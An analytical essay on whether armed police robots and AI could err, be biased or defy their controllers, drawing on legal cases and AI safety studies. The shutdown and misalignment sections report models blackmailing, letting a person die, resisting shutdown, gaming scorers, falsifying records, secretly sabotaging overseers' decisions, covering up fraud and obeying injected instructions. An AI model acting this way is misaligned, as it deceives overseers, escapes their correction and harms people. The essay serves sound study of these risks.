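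A correction may not last, either. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a review of research on how models go wrong, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report that preference training can amplify human raters' biases, and that a bias developers have reduced in one context often returns in another. They are writing about biases in reasoning generally, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first, but racial bias in police advice could return in the same way. A department that corrected racial bias in how its model handles emergency calls would still need to test for it in the model's advice about people on the street.

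### From advice to armed action

The tests only partly support the fear that a police AI would copy people's bad judgements. None of the researchers traced a bias back to the human answers used in training. A model that simply copied human dispatchers would also be expected to show racial bias in the same direction as theirs, but in the call about being followed home, several models showed the opposite bias. The evidence is stronger for a broader worry that irrelevant details change a model's judgement when the facts are unclear, as they are in the encounter with the man holding a phone.

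It is much harder to predict from these tests what an armed machine would do. In some of its explanations in the doorbell test, Claude recommended erring on the side of caution by calling the police. For an armed machine, caution would usually mean not firing, so a model that is too quick to call the police won't necessarily be too quick to shoot. GPT-4's many refusals to give advice also don't show that it would refuse to fire.

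In a second experiment, in December 2023, Azeem and colleagues gave four chatbots a list that included 31 harmful tasks and asked which were acceptable for a model controlling a robot with arms and a camera. Microsoft's CoPilot accepted one harmful task, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight, and HuggingChat, which ran on Meta's Llama 2, ten. All four accepted taking away people's mobility aids. Every chatbot except CoPilot also rated it feasible to sort people entering a secure building into criminals and non-criminals, although nobody can tell who is a criminal by looking.

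Whether the models accepted a task depended heavily on its wording. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. This matters for police work because unlawful orders rarely name the unlawful act. A commander might tell a patrol machine to clear a square by midnight, and the machine would have to recognise that this could involve assault.

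Azeem and colleagues counted a chatbot as unsafe if it failed even one task, which is a reasonable standard for a machine that can injure people. But they ran each version of the test only once per chatbot, and those chatbots are now obsolete. The chatbots only filled in a table, so no robot moved. A real robot might have separate software to block dangerous movements, or it might carry out an order that the chatbot had called unacceptable.

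An encounter on the street also changes as it goes on. If the patrol machine shouts an order, the man may turn suddenly with the phone in his hand, and the machine then has to judge a movement it helped cause. A single question with a single answer can't test for this. A better test would put models through the video simulations that researchers have used with officers, vary the suspect's race and the object in his hand, and record how often each model waited.

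## Could a police AI act against the people who control it?

There is no public record of a police machine defying its operators. Other AI agents have defied their operators, mostly in simulations, though in July 2026 hundreds of agents in a test attacked a real company outside the test. In most of these cases, an instruction or a limit stood in the way of the agent's goal. A patrol machine could face the same conflict because its manufacturer rewarded the wrong thing, or because it learned the wrong goal from a sensible reward.

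### Rewarding the wrong thing

Nobody can measure safe streets minute by minute, so a manufacturer might give the patrol machine a point for each threat it stops. Suppose it meets 100 people in training, of whom five are dangerous and 40 are holding something dark. It can score five points by judging everyone correctly, or 40 by treating every dark object as a weapon and making the person drop it. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so the machine learns to treat harmless people as threats. This is called reward gaming, or reward hacking.

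A machine rewarded with raters' approval can game that too, by writing reports that sound better than its police work.

So far the machine hasn't disobeyed anyone. But suppose the department forbids it to use the Taser on people who are standing still. The machine loses points if it follows the rule, but not if it breaks the rule and reports that everybody moved. If nobody catches the false reports during training, the machine will learn to break its limits and hide it.

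### Learning the wrong goal

Suppose instead that the reward is sound, but in every training exercise the order to stand down came after the suspect had surrendered. "Deal with the suspect" and "obey the supervisor" then always led to the same behaviour, so nobody could tell from high scores which one the machine had learned. On a real street, the supervisor orders it to stand down while the man with the phone is still standing there. A machine that learned to obey will stop, but if it learned to deal with the suspect, the order gets in the way of its goal. Researchers call the second case goal misgeneralisation.

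A machine can resist being switched off simply because it scores the outcomes in which it keeps running more highly, even if it has no survival instinct. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a model of this by Elliott Thornley. Suppose the machine values finishing its patrol at 10 and being switched off at 0, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the off button. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average. If interfering cuts the chance of a press to 10%, it is worth 9, so the machine interferes.

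The result assumes that the machine's choices depend only on outcomes, not on whether it tampered with the button. If training took off 10 points for tampering, then tampering would be worth −1 and the machine would leave the button alone. But the penalty has to cover every kind of tampering, or the machine may switch to a kind that isn't penalized, like the drone in the Air Force officer's story.

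Thorstad is sceptical that such arguments show a danger to humanity. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and most goals would suffer in a global catastrophe. The point about catastrophe is much less reassuring for police work, because one man's death would not interfere with most goals a patrol machine might have. Thorstad also objects that the technical solutions make AI systems worse at their jobs. A city might accept a worse machine if its only fault was standing down too readily.

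### Simulated blackmail and a simulated death

*Agentic misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes the best-known experiments on agents that turn against their operators. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, each acting as an email agent at a fictional firm. In the main test, each model had the goal of serving American interests. It then read that the firm was changing direction and would replace it that afternoon, and that the executive responsible was having an affair.

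Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. Qwen3 did so in nine, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Removing the conflict over goals lowered the rates, but Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs when its replacement would have the same goals. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

Anthropic then tested whether models would let someone die. The executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the agent could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services, though its instructions allowed this only for false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in almost none. The company left out models that had cancelled more than 1% of calls when the scenario gave them no motive to let the executive die, because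 those models might have misunderstood the situation.

These percentages don't estimate how often agents would kill in real life. Anthropic calls the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Its researchers removed the harmless options and rewrote the prompts until their own models misbehaved, and they found that models preferred ethical methods when these were available. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team who said the blackmail exercise was meant to produce something vivid to describe to policymakers. That motive doesn't make the results false, but it is a good reason to treat them as proof that models can behave this way rather than as a forecast.

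Telling Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people or exploit their private affairs cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, so a written ban reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it. The assigned goal also mattered in a test about leaking secrets, where Claude Opus 4 leaked them in 84% of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A police department's choice of main goal for its AI, such as "stop threats", could therefore affect how safely the AI behaves.

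Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios from the original test. They also found new failures in other simulations.

### When someone presses the off button

Several experiments have tested whether models let people switch them off. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad's summary, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown.

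An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions an operator gives before a conversation begins. A police department would probably put its own rules there.

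*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) offers ambiguous instructions as a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it treated the maths problems as its main job. When the researchers made clear that shutting down came first, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. Models also always complied when asked to shut down after finishing the task.

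If this explanation is right, much of the problem is easy to fix. Officers would still have to give clear orders, though, and many orders in police encounters are unclear. "Hold on", for example, could mean stop or keep hold of the suspect. A police AI that misunderstood the order could kill the suspect even if it had no drive to preserve itself.

The experiment with the robot most like the patrol machine used a robot dog. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model had to patrol a room using the robot's camera. When the model saw a person press a red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN", it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

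With only ten trials, three failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The button also worked through software that the model could reach. A switch that physically cut the power would be much harder to defeat, but someone would have to either get close enough to an armed machine to press it or rely on a radio link.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that agents pass by breaking into target software. It had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some of their tasks impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined a real attack on Hugging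 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They had already found a way to produce the answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify cheats, so they also tried to falsify that record. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

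This is reward gaming on a large scale. The agents pursued a high score on a test that OpenAI meant as a measure of hacking skill. Nobody had told them to harm Hugging Face, and they showed no particular wish to. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But they still attacked the company, and a patrol machine that shot a man to improve its score would hurt him just as badly without malice.

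Police departments would rely on a machine's records after a shooting, so the way the agents handled their own records is another warning. More than 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified results, though these were small, easily noticed tests. The investigators saw no agent successfully alter the original records later. A department would be wise to store a machine's video and logs where the machine can't change them.

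Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and covered only part of the incident. An internal OpenAI model that the company describes as highly persistent accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models, like OpenAI's agents, broke into other organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, so even a company looking for such incidents in its own records can overlook one.

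### Agents that overrule or report their users

An agent can also defy its operator because it thinks the operator is wrong. Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional AI research project. The team had decided to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, and the agent had already objected. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly prevented the change, sometimes while reporting that everything had gone to plan. In eight more runs, it intervened openly. Most other models never sabotaged the work in secret, but they openly overrode the team in 2 to 13 of 20 runs.

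In another simulation, a model worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him and altered the record of the payment. In another, it sent evidence to a lawyer and, after the founder told it to stop, later warned the investors. The 2025 safety report on Claude 4 drew attention to models reporting users without being asked, and it inspired the programmer Theo Browne to build a test called SnitchBench, as Willison notes.

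The equivalent for a police machine would be reporting an officer. If the officer is beating a handcuffed man, most people would want somebody to find out. But a model may misread the scene, and a message to a journalist could expose an informant or the victim. Lynch and colleagues argue that the safer response to suspected fraud is to refuse further help. OpenAI's published rules for its models also forbid them to act on their own as enforcers of law or morality. Refusing would keep the machine from joining in, but it wouldn't help the handcuffed man. A department could reduce the conflict by deciding beforehand which outside body the machine may alert, and when.

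A model's opinions could also affect its judgement of another AI. Lynch and colleagues asked models whether an AI had followed its instructions. The AI had refused, on moral grounds, to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress other AIs, so the correct answer was always no. When Claude Mythos Preview read that answering no would help train future models not to refuse, it wrongly answered yes 85.6% of the time. When answering yes would discourage refusals instead, the rate fell to 16.7%. A stricter definition of following instructions cut the 85.6% rate to 6.7%, partly because the model often declined to answer.

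A police department might use one model to review another's use of force. If the reviewer knew that an answer of "unjustified" would lead to retraining, its answer could depend on whether it approved of the retraining. In the experiment, which used cases that Claude models tend to care about, models from other companies made far fewer such errors. A department could keep the consequences out of the reviewer's instructions, but the model might still infer them.

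### How much of this carries over to police machines?

Nearly all these agents could send messages, change files or write software. A patrol machine that can only wait, repeat an order, call an officer or fire a Taser can't blackmail anyone. If separate hardware keeps the Taser locked until an officer approves, the machine also has far fewer ways to disobey. The safest police machine would probably run narrow software that recognises objects and follows a fixed route.

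But manufacturers may choose a general model because it can talk to people and handle situations that nobody programmed it for. Using these models with robots is also getting easier. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams made up of eight employees with no robotics expertise tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed. By late 2026, researchers were testing general models as robot controllers without task-specific training.

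*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five harmful requests, first in text and then while the models controlled a two-armed robot. One request was to "stab the thing that's not the bread", when the other objects were a knife and a baby doll. Another was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests in text, but about 19% when they controlled a simulated robot through its cameras. Six of the models then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

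This suggests that a chatbot's good behavior may not carry over to a police machine. It also gives less reason to fear rebellion, because the robots were following people's instructions.

### Error and obedience, or rebellion?

Sceptics can argue that a police AI is much more likely to kill through error or obedience than by defying the people who control it. The robot tests contain examples of both. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll, and both Sol models described it in terms such as "a bag of pink food". Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 trials and still tried to pour the two chemicals together in 18 of them. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the doll and stabbed it anyway. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, but the model had refused to do it in every text test.

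Sun and colleagues also found that only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started a task, which suggests that models check for harm at the beginning and rarely again. In the case of the man with the phone, the most important evidence might appear halfway through the task, when he turns round and the screen lights up.

A police AI that obeys orders is dangerous when those orders are harmful, and Azeem and colleagues had already found that chatbots accepted harmful robot tasks. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that AI agents have also covered up fraud and violent crime. In the simulated fraud, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the founder's records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A corrupt officer might find an AI that covers up crimes more useful than a human partner who could testify against him.

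The order may not come from the police. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents had to keep a simulated crew alive, but an attacker had planted other instructions in the data they read. In 35 runs, the whole crew died while the agent kept life support switched off. Of the 90 runs in which an agent turned life support off, the agent tried to restore it at least once in 45, and in 26 of those it turned it off again. A patrol machine hears strangers and reads signs all day, so it would need to distinguish its orders from everything else it takes in.

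Thorstad also objects that the maths test of shutdown involved no serious harm, that it was one study of one task, and that once the models had been told to allow shutdown, most of the resistance came from Grok 4. These are fair points. The robot dog test has since added a second kind of task, but the dog didn't threaten anyone either. On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right about which deaths would be more common.

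Rare disobedience could still matter in a large fleet. Suppose a city has 500 patrol machines running one model, and each receives one order a day to stand down, or 182,500 orders a year in total. If the model ignores one in 10,000, the city will have about 18 disobeyed orders a year. That rate would be hard to rule out by testing. Even if the department staged 1,000 orders and the model obeyed every one, the department could be 95% confident only that the model ignores fewer than about three in 1,000. A rate of three in 1,000 would mean nearly 550 disobeyed orders a year.

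Using many copies of a model multiplies its mistakes as well as any rebellion, so it doesn't make rebellion the more likely cause of death. Five hundred copies might all misunderstand an order in the same way at the same moment, for example when headquarters recalls them with one badly worded message. Human officers disobey orders too, but 500 of them are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Using some machines to stop others may not work either. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which some defied instructions in order to protect other AI agents from being shut down.

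Disobedience also makes other failures harder to correct. If the patrol machine mistakes the phone for a gun, a supervisor watching the video can still save the man by ordering the machine to stand down, if it obeys. The supervisor also needs to see what is really happening. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can halt AI agents, warns that a system can manipulate the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. A supervisor who sees only the machine's summary, "armed man, refusing commands", may never give the order.

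## What would "serve and protect" require of a machine?

Someone has to give a patrol machine a purpose, even if a supervisor can order it to stand down. Many American police departments paint the motto "to protect and to serve" on their cars, but it leaves out most of what the law says about force, and US courts don't treat it as a promise to protect anyone in particular. A manufacturer that turned the motto into a formula could build a machine that keeps expected deaths as low as possible, even though most of the people it shoots would have killed nobody.

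### From patrol cars to RoboCop

According to the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD, 1963), its internal magazine *BEAT* held a contest in February 1955 for a police academy motto. Officer Joseph S. Dorobek won with "To Protect and to Serve", which the academy used to remind trainees of the purpose of their profession. In November 1963 the city council passed an ordinance, and the words went onto the department's patrol cars beside the city seal. Other US departments later adopted their own versions.

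In the 1987 film *RoboCop*, a corporation rebuilds a murdered Detroit officer as a cyborg and programs him with three directives similar to the "serve and protect" motto: serve the public trust, protect the innocent, and uphold the law. A secret fourth directive stops him from acting against the company's executives.

Dorobek wrote for recruits who would also learn the law, train with colleagues and answer to a sergeant. A machine that had only the directives would have to get all of that from a few words. To follow "protect the innocent", it would have to tell who is innocent, which police usually can't. The phrase also leaves out the guilty, although an armed robber has a right to life too. In the film, the third directive, to uphold the law, stops RoboCop from killing the gang leader who murdered him.

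The company's other robot, ED-209, has no such limit. During a boardroom demonstration, it tells a volunteer to drop a gun, then shoots him after he drops it. *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (Asaro, 2016), a draft paper on automating police force, argues that a police robot must ease off when a suspect raises his hands or says "Don't shoot!" Asaro thinks the robot must give everyone the chance to surrender, even though some suspects would fool it by pretending to.

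### No general duty to protect

The leading US case on the duty to protect is *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1989. Joshua DeShaney lived with his father in Wisconsin. In 1983 hospital staff reported suspicious injuries to the county three times. After the first report, a court briefly placed Joshua in the hospital's custody, then returned him to his father. A county caseworker recorded further injuries she saw on her visits but did nothing more. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights, because the Constitution restrains the government from harming people but doesn't generally oblige it to protect them from one another.

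The government does, however, owe care to people it has locked up, since they can't look after themselves, and state law may create duties that the Constitution doesn't. The court also noted that a state may not selectively deny protection to "disfavored minorities". That could matter for software that ranks emergency calls differently by race, though a court would normally want proof that the city intended to discriminate.

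The court went further in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005). Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her husband, who took their three daughters from outside her home in Colorado one evening in June 1999. According to her complaint, she called the police repeatedly, and they told her to wait until ten, then until midnight. When she went to the station at 12:50, the officer who took her report went to dinner. At 3:20 her husband arrived at the station and opened fire. Police shot him dead and found the girls' bodies in his truck.

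The back of the restraining order told officers "YOU SHALL ARREST" anyone they had good reason to believe had violated it. The court held that the police still had some discretion, because American officers have long exercised it under laws that sound mandatory. It added that even if enforcement had been mandatory, Gonzales would not necessarily have had a personal right to it.

A programmer who read the same words would probably take "shall" to mean "always". The resulting machine would have looked for Gonzales's husband at once, but it might also arrest a father who brought his children home an hour late because of traffic. A machine with discretion would spare that father, but it might make the same mistake as the police in Castle Rock. The decision covers only what Gonzales could sue for, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two designs.

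A city can promise more protection than the Constitution requires. It could, for example, program its dispatch software to send an officer whenever someone with a restraining order calls. European human rights law already requires more. Since *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), authorities in Europe can be found in violation of the right to life if they know of a real and immediate risk to a particular person and don't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

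### When police may shoot

The law is much more detailed about what police may not do. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court considered the case of Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect whom a Memphis officer shot in the back of the head as he climbed a fence. The officer was reasonably sure that Garner was unarmed. The court ruled that police may not use deadly force just to stop a suspect from fleeing. They need good reason to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others, and they must warn him first where feasible.

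*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham left in. Other officers handcuffed Graham and dismissed his friend's explanation, and he ended up with a broken foot. The court said judges must ask whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. They should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. They must also allow for the split-second decisions officers often have to make.

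In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), an officer near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, the officer jumped onto the door sill and, about two seconds later, shot him dead. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds. The Supreme Court unanimously told them to consider the whole encounter, but it did not decide how much an officer's own role in creating the danger should count against him.

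A manufacturer could easily build the rejected approach into a machine by accident. A model that processes only the last few frames of video would detect the man with the phone spinning round with a dark object in his hand. It would not account for the machine having come up behind him and shouted, or for his earphones.

The United Nations set a stricter standard in 1990 in its Basic Principles on the use of force and firearms, which Asaro reprints. The principles are not a treaty. Principle 9 allows officers to use guns only against serious dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are not enough. Intentional killing must be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Principle 10 requires a clear warning and enough time for the person to respond, so a warning that the man with the phone can't hear would probably not count. Officers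 may skip these steps if they would be dangerous or pointless.

The two standards differ most over whether police must choose the least forceful option that would work. US federal courts generally ask whether the force was reasonable and don't require this, while Principle 9 comes much closer to requiring it. Asaro points out that many US rules also let police use force just to make people obey lawful orders. He thinks building a robot to those rules would be irresponsible, and that a designer should follow local law only where it is stricter than the international standard. A US manufacturer might object that elected legislatures, not engineers, should set the rules. But a more restrained machine would rarely break the law, which mostly says what police *may* do.

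Whichever rule the designer picks, the machine has to recognise threats. Asaro argues that this means judging what a person intends, which is far harder than spotting an object. Almost anything can be a weapon, including a crutch, and police have shot people holding toy guns. They have also shot deaf people who didn't follow spoken orders. Even experts can interpret the same movement very differently. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King in 1991, experts used a frame-by-frame analysis of the video to argue that a movement of his ankle showed he meant to get up and fight. Other viewers saw a man reacting to being hit. A designer would have to decide whose interpretation the machine should learn.

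### The motto as a formula

Suppose the manufacturer reduces "protect" to a numerical rule: choose the action with the fewest expected deaths. The machine meets a man who it estimates has probability p of killing three people. If it shoots, he is certain to die and the three are safe.

- Expected deaths if it waits: 3 × p
- Expected deaths if it shoots: 1

If someone might kill three others, shooting that person results in fewer expected deaths once the chance of the killings is above one third. A machine that follows this rule would shoot all 300 people it meets who each have a 34% chance of killing three others. If its estimates are exactly right, it kills 300 people to save the 306 whom 102 of them would have killed. The other 198, about two thirds of those it shot, would have killed nobody.

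Someone who cares only about totals could defend this, since six more people are alive. The law doesn't demand certainty, and officers sometimes reasonably shoot people who turn out to be harmless. But the formula sets no minimum level of confidence. With n possible victims, the threshold is 1/n, so the man with the phone would be in more danger from this machine outside a crowded stadium than in an empty street. In front of 50 people, the threshold falls to 2%, and near that threshold about 49 of every 50 people the machine shot would have killed nobody.

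The formula also fails in the opposite direction. If a man is about to stab one person to death, waiting leads to at most one expected death and shooting leads to exactly one, so the formula never favors shooting. An officer, however, could lawfully shoot to save the victim if nothing less would work. The designer could fix this by counting a suspect's life as half a bystander's. The machine would then defend a single victim once p passed 50%, but with three possible victims the threshold would drop from one third to one sixth, and the machine would kill even more harmless people.

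The formula omits several legal requirements. One is imminence, because p doesn't indicate *when* the killing would happen. If a man has a 40% chance of killing three people next month, the formula recommends shooting him today, although the police have weeks to investigate or arrest him. It also omits necessity, because it compares shooting only with doing nothing. The machine could instead call an officer, back away, or put itself between the man and the people he threatens. A designer can add such options, but somebody then has to estimate how well each would work, and the machine will never evaluate an option that nobody listed.

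A warning has no value in the formula unless someone has measured how many lives warnings save. It might even count as a harm, because it gives an attacker time to act. But under Principle 10, the officer owes a warning to the person who might be shot.

The formula also treats p as a fact about the man, but the machine's behaviour can change it. Asaro warns that a robot with a fixed model of how people behave could provoke the actions it predicts. If it aims a gun at a frightened man, he may run or reach for something, which would raise p. Asaro adds that even a good statistical prediction isn't knowledge of what this particular person will do, and may not justify an act as irreversible as killing him.

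A better design would apply the legal conditions first. The machine could consider lethal force only if someone's life was in immediate danger, lesser means would not work, and it had given a warning where possible. It would compare expected deaths only after these conditions were met, for example to avoid hitting bystanders. The conditions would rule out most of the 300 shootings if the machine could judge them correctly, but "immediate danger" is no easier for software to recognise than "threat".

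### Nothing of its own to defend

*Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro's published paper (2016), starts from the fact that states authorise police to use violence to protect people from immediate threats. Often the person under threat is the officer. In his draft, he argues that a robot has no life to lose, so it can't claim self-defence and could use violent force only when somebody else was in danger.

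An officer who shoots a man might explain that the man turned quickly, that the officer saw something dark, and that he feared for his life. Under *Graham*, a court would allow for that fear and for the speed of events. A machine patrolling alone has no fear to allow for, so much of that explanation would not apply to it. Asaro also thinks it would make no sense to kill someone who threatens only himself.

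Asaro notes that Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, argued that armed police robots would require new rules on force. One reason may be that courts applying *Graham* judge force by what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, and here there may be no officer on the scene. If a court imagined an officer in the machine's place, it would give the machine the benefit of a fear that nobody felt. It would make more sense to ask what a machine could safely have done, including letting a person hit it.

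The man may even have a right to hit it. In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) explain that US law generally lets people use proportionate force to defend themselves if they reasonably believe, even mistakenly, that they face imminent physical harm. Because a robot is property, destroying it can be a proportionate response to a fairly minor threat. They imagine a robot that quietly follows someone home at night, keeping a distance its software defines as polite. If it then speeds up to overtake, the frightened person might be justified in smashing it.

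Zhu and colleagues want robotics companies to state publicly that a person's safety always comes before a robot's. Their argument is about robots in general, and people have much less freedom to resist the police than to fend off a delivery robot. Still, the man with the phone might not realise that the robot behind him belongs to the police, and if he swings at it, that alone is no reason for it to shoot.

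But if the man pulls the gun off the patrol machine, everyone nearby is in danger, and there is again a reason to use force. The threat would exist only because the machine carried a gun. It would help to use a gun that stops working when someone removes it, or to leave the machine unarmed.

### More options, or an easier shot?

A machine that can safely take a bullet can also give police more time. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, made this argument against San Francisco's plan for lethal robots. *San Francisco Vote to Allow Police Use of Deadly Robots Spurs Concern* (Silva, 2022) quotes him as calling the plan "the exact opposite" of what police should use robots for. A robot puts distance between officers and an armed suspect, and Scharre thinks police should use that distance to find alternatives to killing the suspect. Welinder made a similar suggestion in a comment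 on the Dallas case for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, writing that robots could make some threats less immediate and help police arrest an armed suspect with nondeadly force.

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva says that using a robot keeps the operator away from the scene, which removes the pressure to shoot before being shot and ought to calm things down. The post also raises the worry that police will use the robot to kill anyway. A robot that can deliver a bomb can usually deliver tear gas or a stun grenade too, so each time police send one to kill, they may be passing up a less lethal option.

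US law does little to push police to use less force. The ACLU points out that the constitutional test is generally the same whether police kill with a gun or a remote-controlled robot. A commentator for the Future of Life Institute compares the command that set off the Dallas bomb to a sniper pulling a trigger. If courts don't require the least forceful option, police can lawfully kill with a robot even when it gives them a way to avoid killing. Under Principle 9, the same robot would make killing harder to justify, because police would have to explain why its other tools weren't enough.

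Scharre describes how police should use robots, while the critics predict how police will use them, so both could be right. A department could settle the question for its own officers by requiring them to try the robot's less forceful tools first, unless someone would probably die in the meantime.

### Stopping a gunman without shooting him

An experiment on school shootings gives some idea of what an unarmed machine could do. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025) asked 150 male university students and staff to play a gunman in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. They wore headsets and had five minutes to shoot as many people as they could. Most of them faced two robots, one on each floor, which tried to distract them.

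Some robots raced to where their software expected the gunman to be five seconds later, and others followed five metres behind him. The robots had no guns. Depending on the group, they used their presence alone, added flashing lights and a siren, or added puffs of smoke as well.

| What the robots did | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 |
| Got in the way | 32.1 |
| Got in the way with lights and a siren | 29.2 |
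| Followed behind with lights, a siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Got in the way with lights, a siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most disruptive robots cut the number of victims by almost half. Smoke seems to have made the biggest difference. Among the robots that got in the way, adding smoke to the lights and siren reduced victims by more than a third, and this result remained statistically significant after McClurg corrected for the number of comparisons. Lights and a siren alone had no clear effect. Together, the robot groups had 25.5% fewer victims than the group without robots, but that difference narrowly missed significance after the correction.

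The people who played the shooter in the experiment were not murderers, but McClurg cites earlier research in which people in this role fired about as many shots and hit about as many victims as real school shooters. The robots always knew where the gunman was and their sensors never failed, which would not be true of real robots. McClurg leaves for later research whether smoke would slow down escaping pupils, and what would happen if a gunman learned to ignore the robots or destroyed them. Smoke might also blind arriving police officers.

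Even so, the idea fits the motto better than a gun does. These robots acted autonomously, but a mistake would be much easier to put right. If the cameras mistook a pupil with a phone for a gunman, the siren and smoke could cause panic and injuries, but he would probably live. Some proposed bans might cover such a robot too. The Policing Project wants to prohibit police from using robots to physically threaten people, and a machine that charges at someone through smoke might well count. A legislature could write an exception for using robots against people who are already shooting.

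The threshold for shooting depends on what other options the machine has. Suppose smoke cut deaths by 46.6%, as it cut victims in the best group, and harmed nobody itself. Expected deaths with smoke would be about 1.6 × p, so the machine would shoot only once p passed 62%, compared with 33% when its only alternative was to wait. Just above 62%, nearly two in five of the people it killed would still have been people who would have killed nobody.

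## If a police machine kills wrongly, who answers for it?

The most common proposal for controlling armed police machines is to require a named person to authorise each use of force, as San Francisco's short-lived robot policy did. The rule is meant to let that person stop a bad shot, and to make clear who made the decision if they allow one. But an officer who has no real means of judging whether someone is a threat will stop few bad shots and may still be blamed for those she approves. Her approval also doesn't settle who pays damages. Under US law, the victim's family could sue the officer, the city and the manufacturer, and lose against all three.

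### Why people defer to machines

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up their own judgement when a machine disagrees. In the first of two experiments, 135 people played the commander of an armed drone. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemy fighters or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

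The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and in 61.9% their decision about the missile was the opposite of what their first answer implied. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after the robot disagreed, their final answers were right in only 53.8%, close to chance. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, so such a disclaimer offers little protection.

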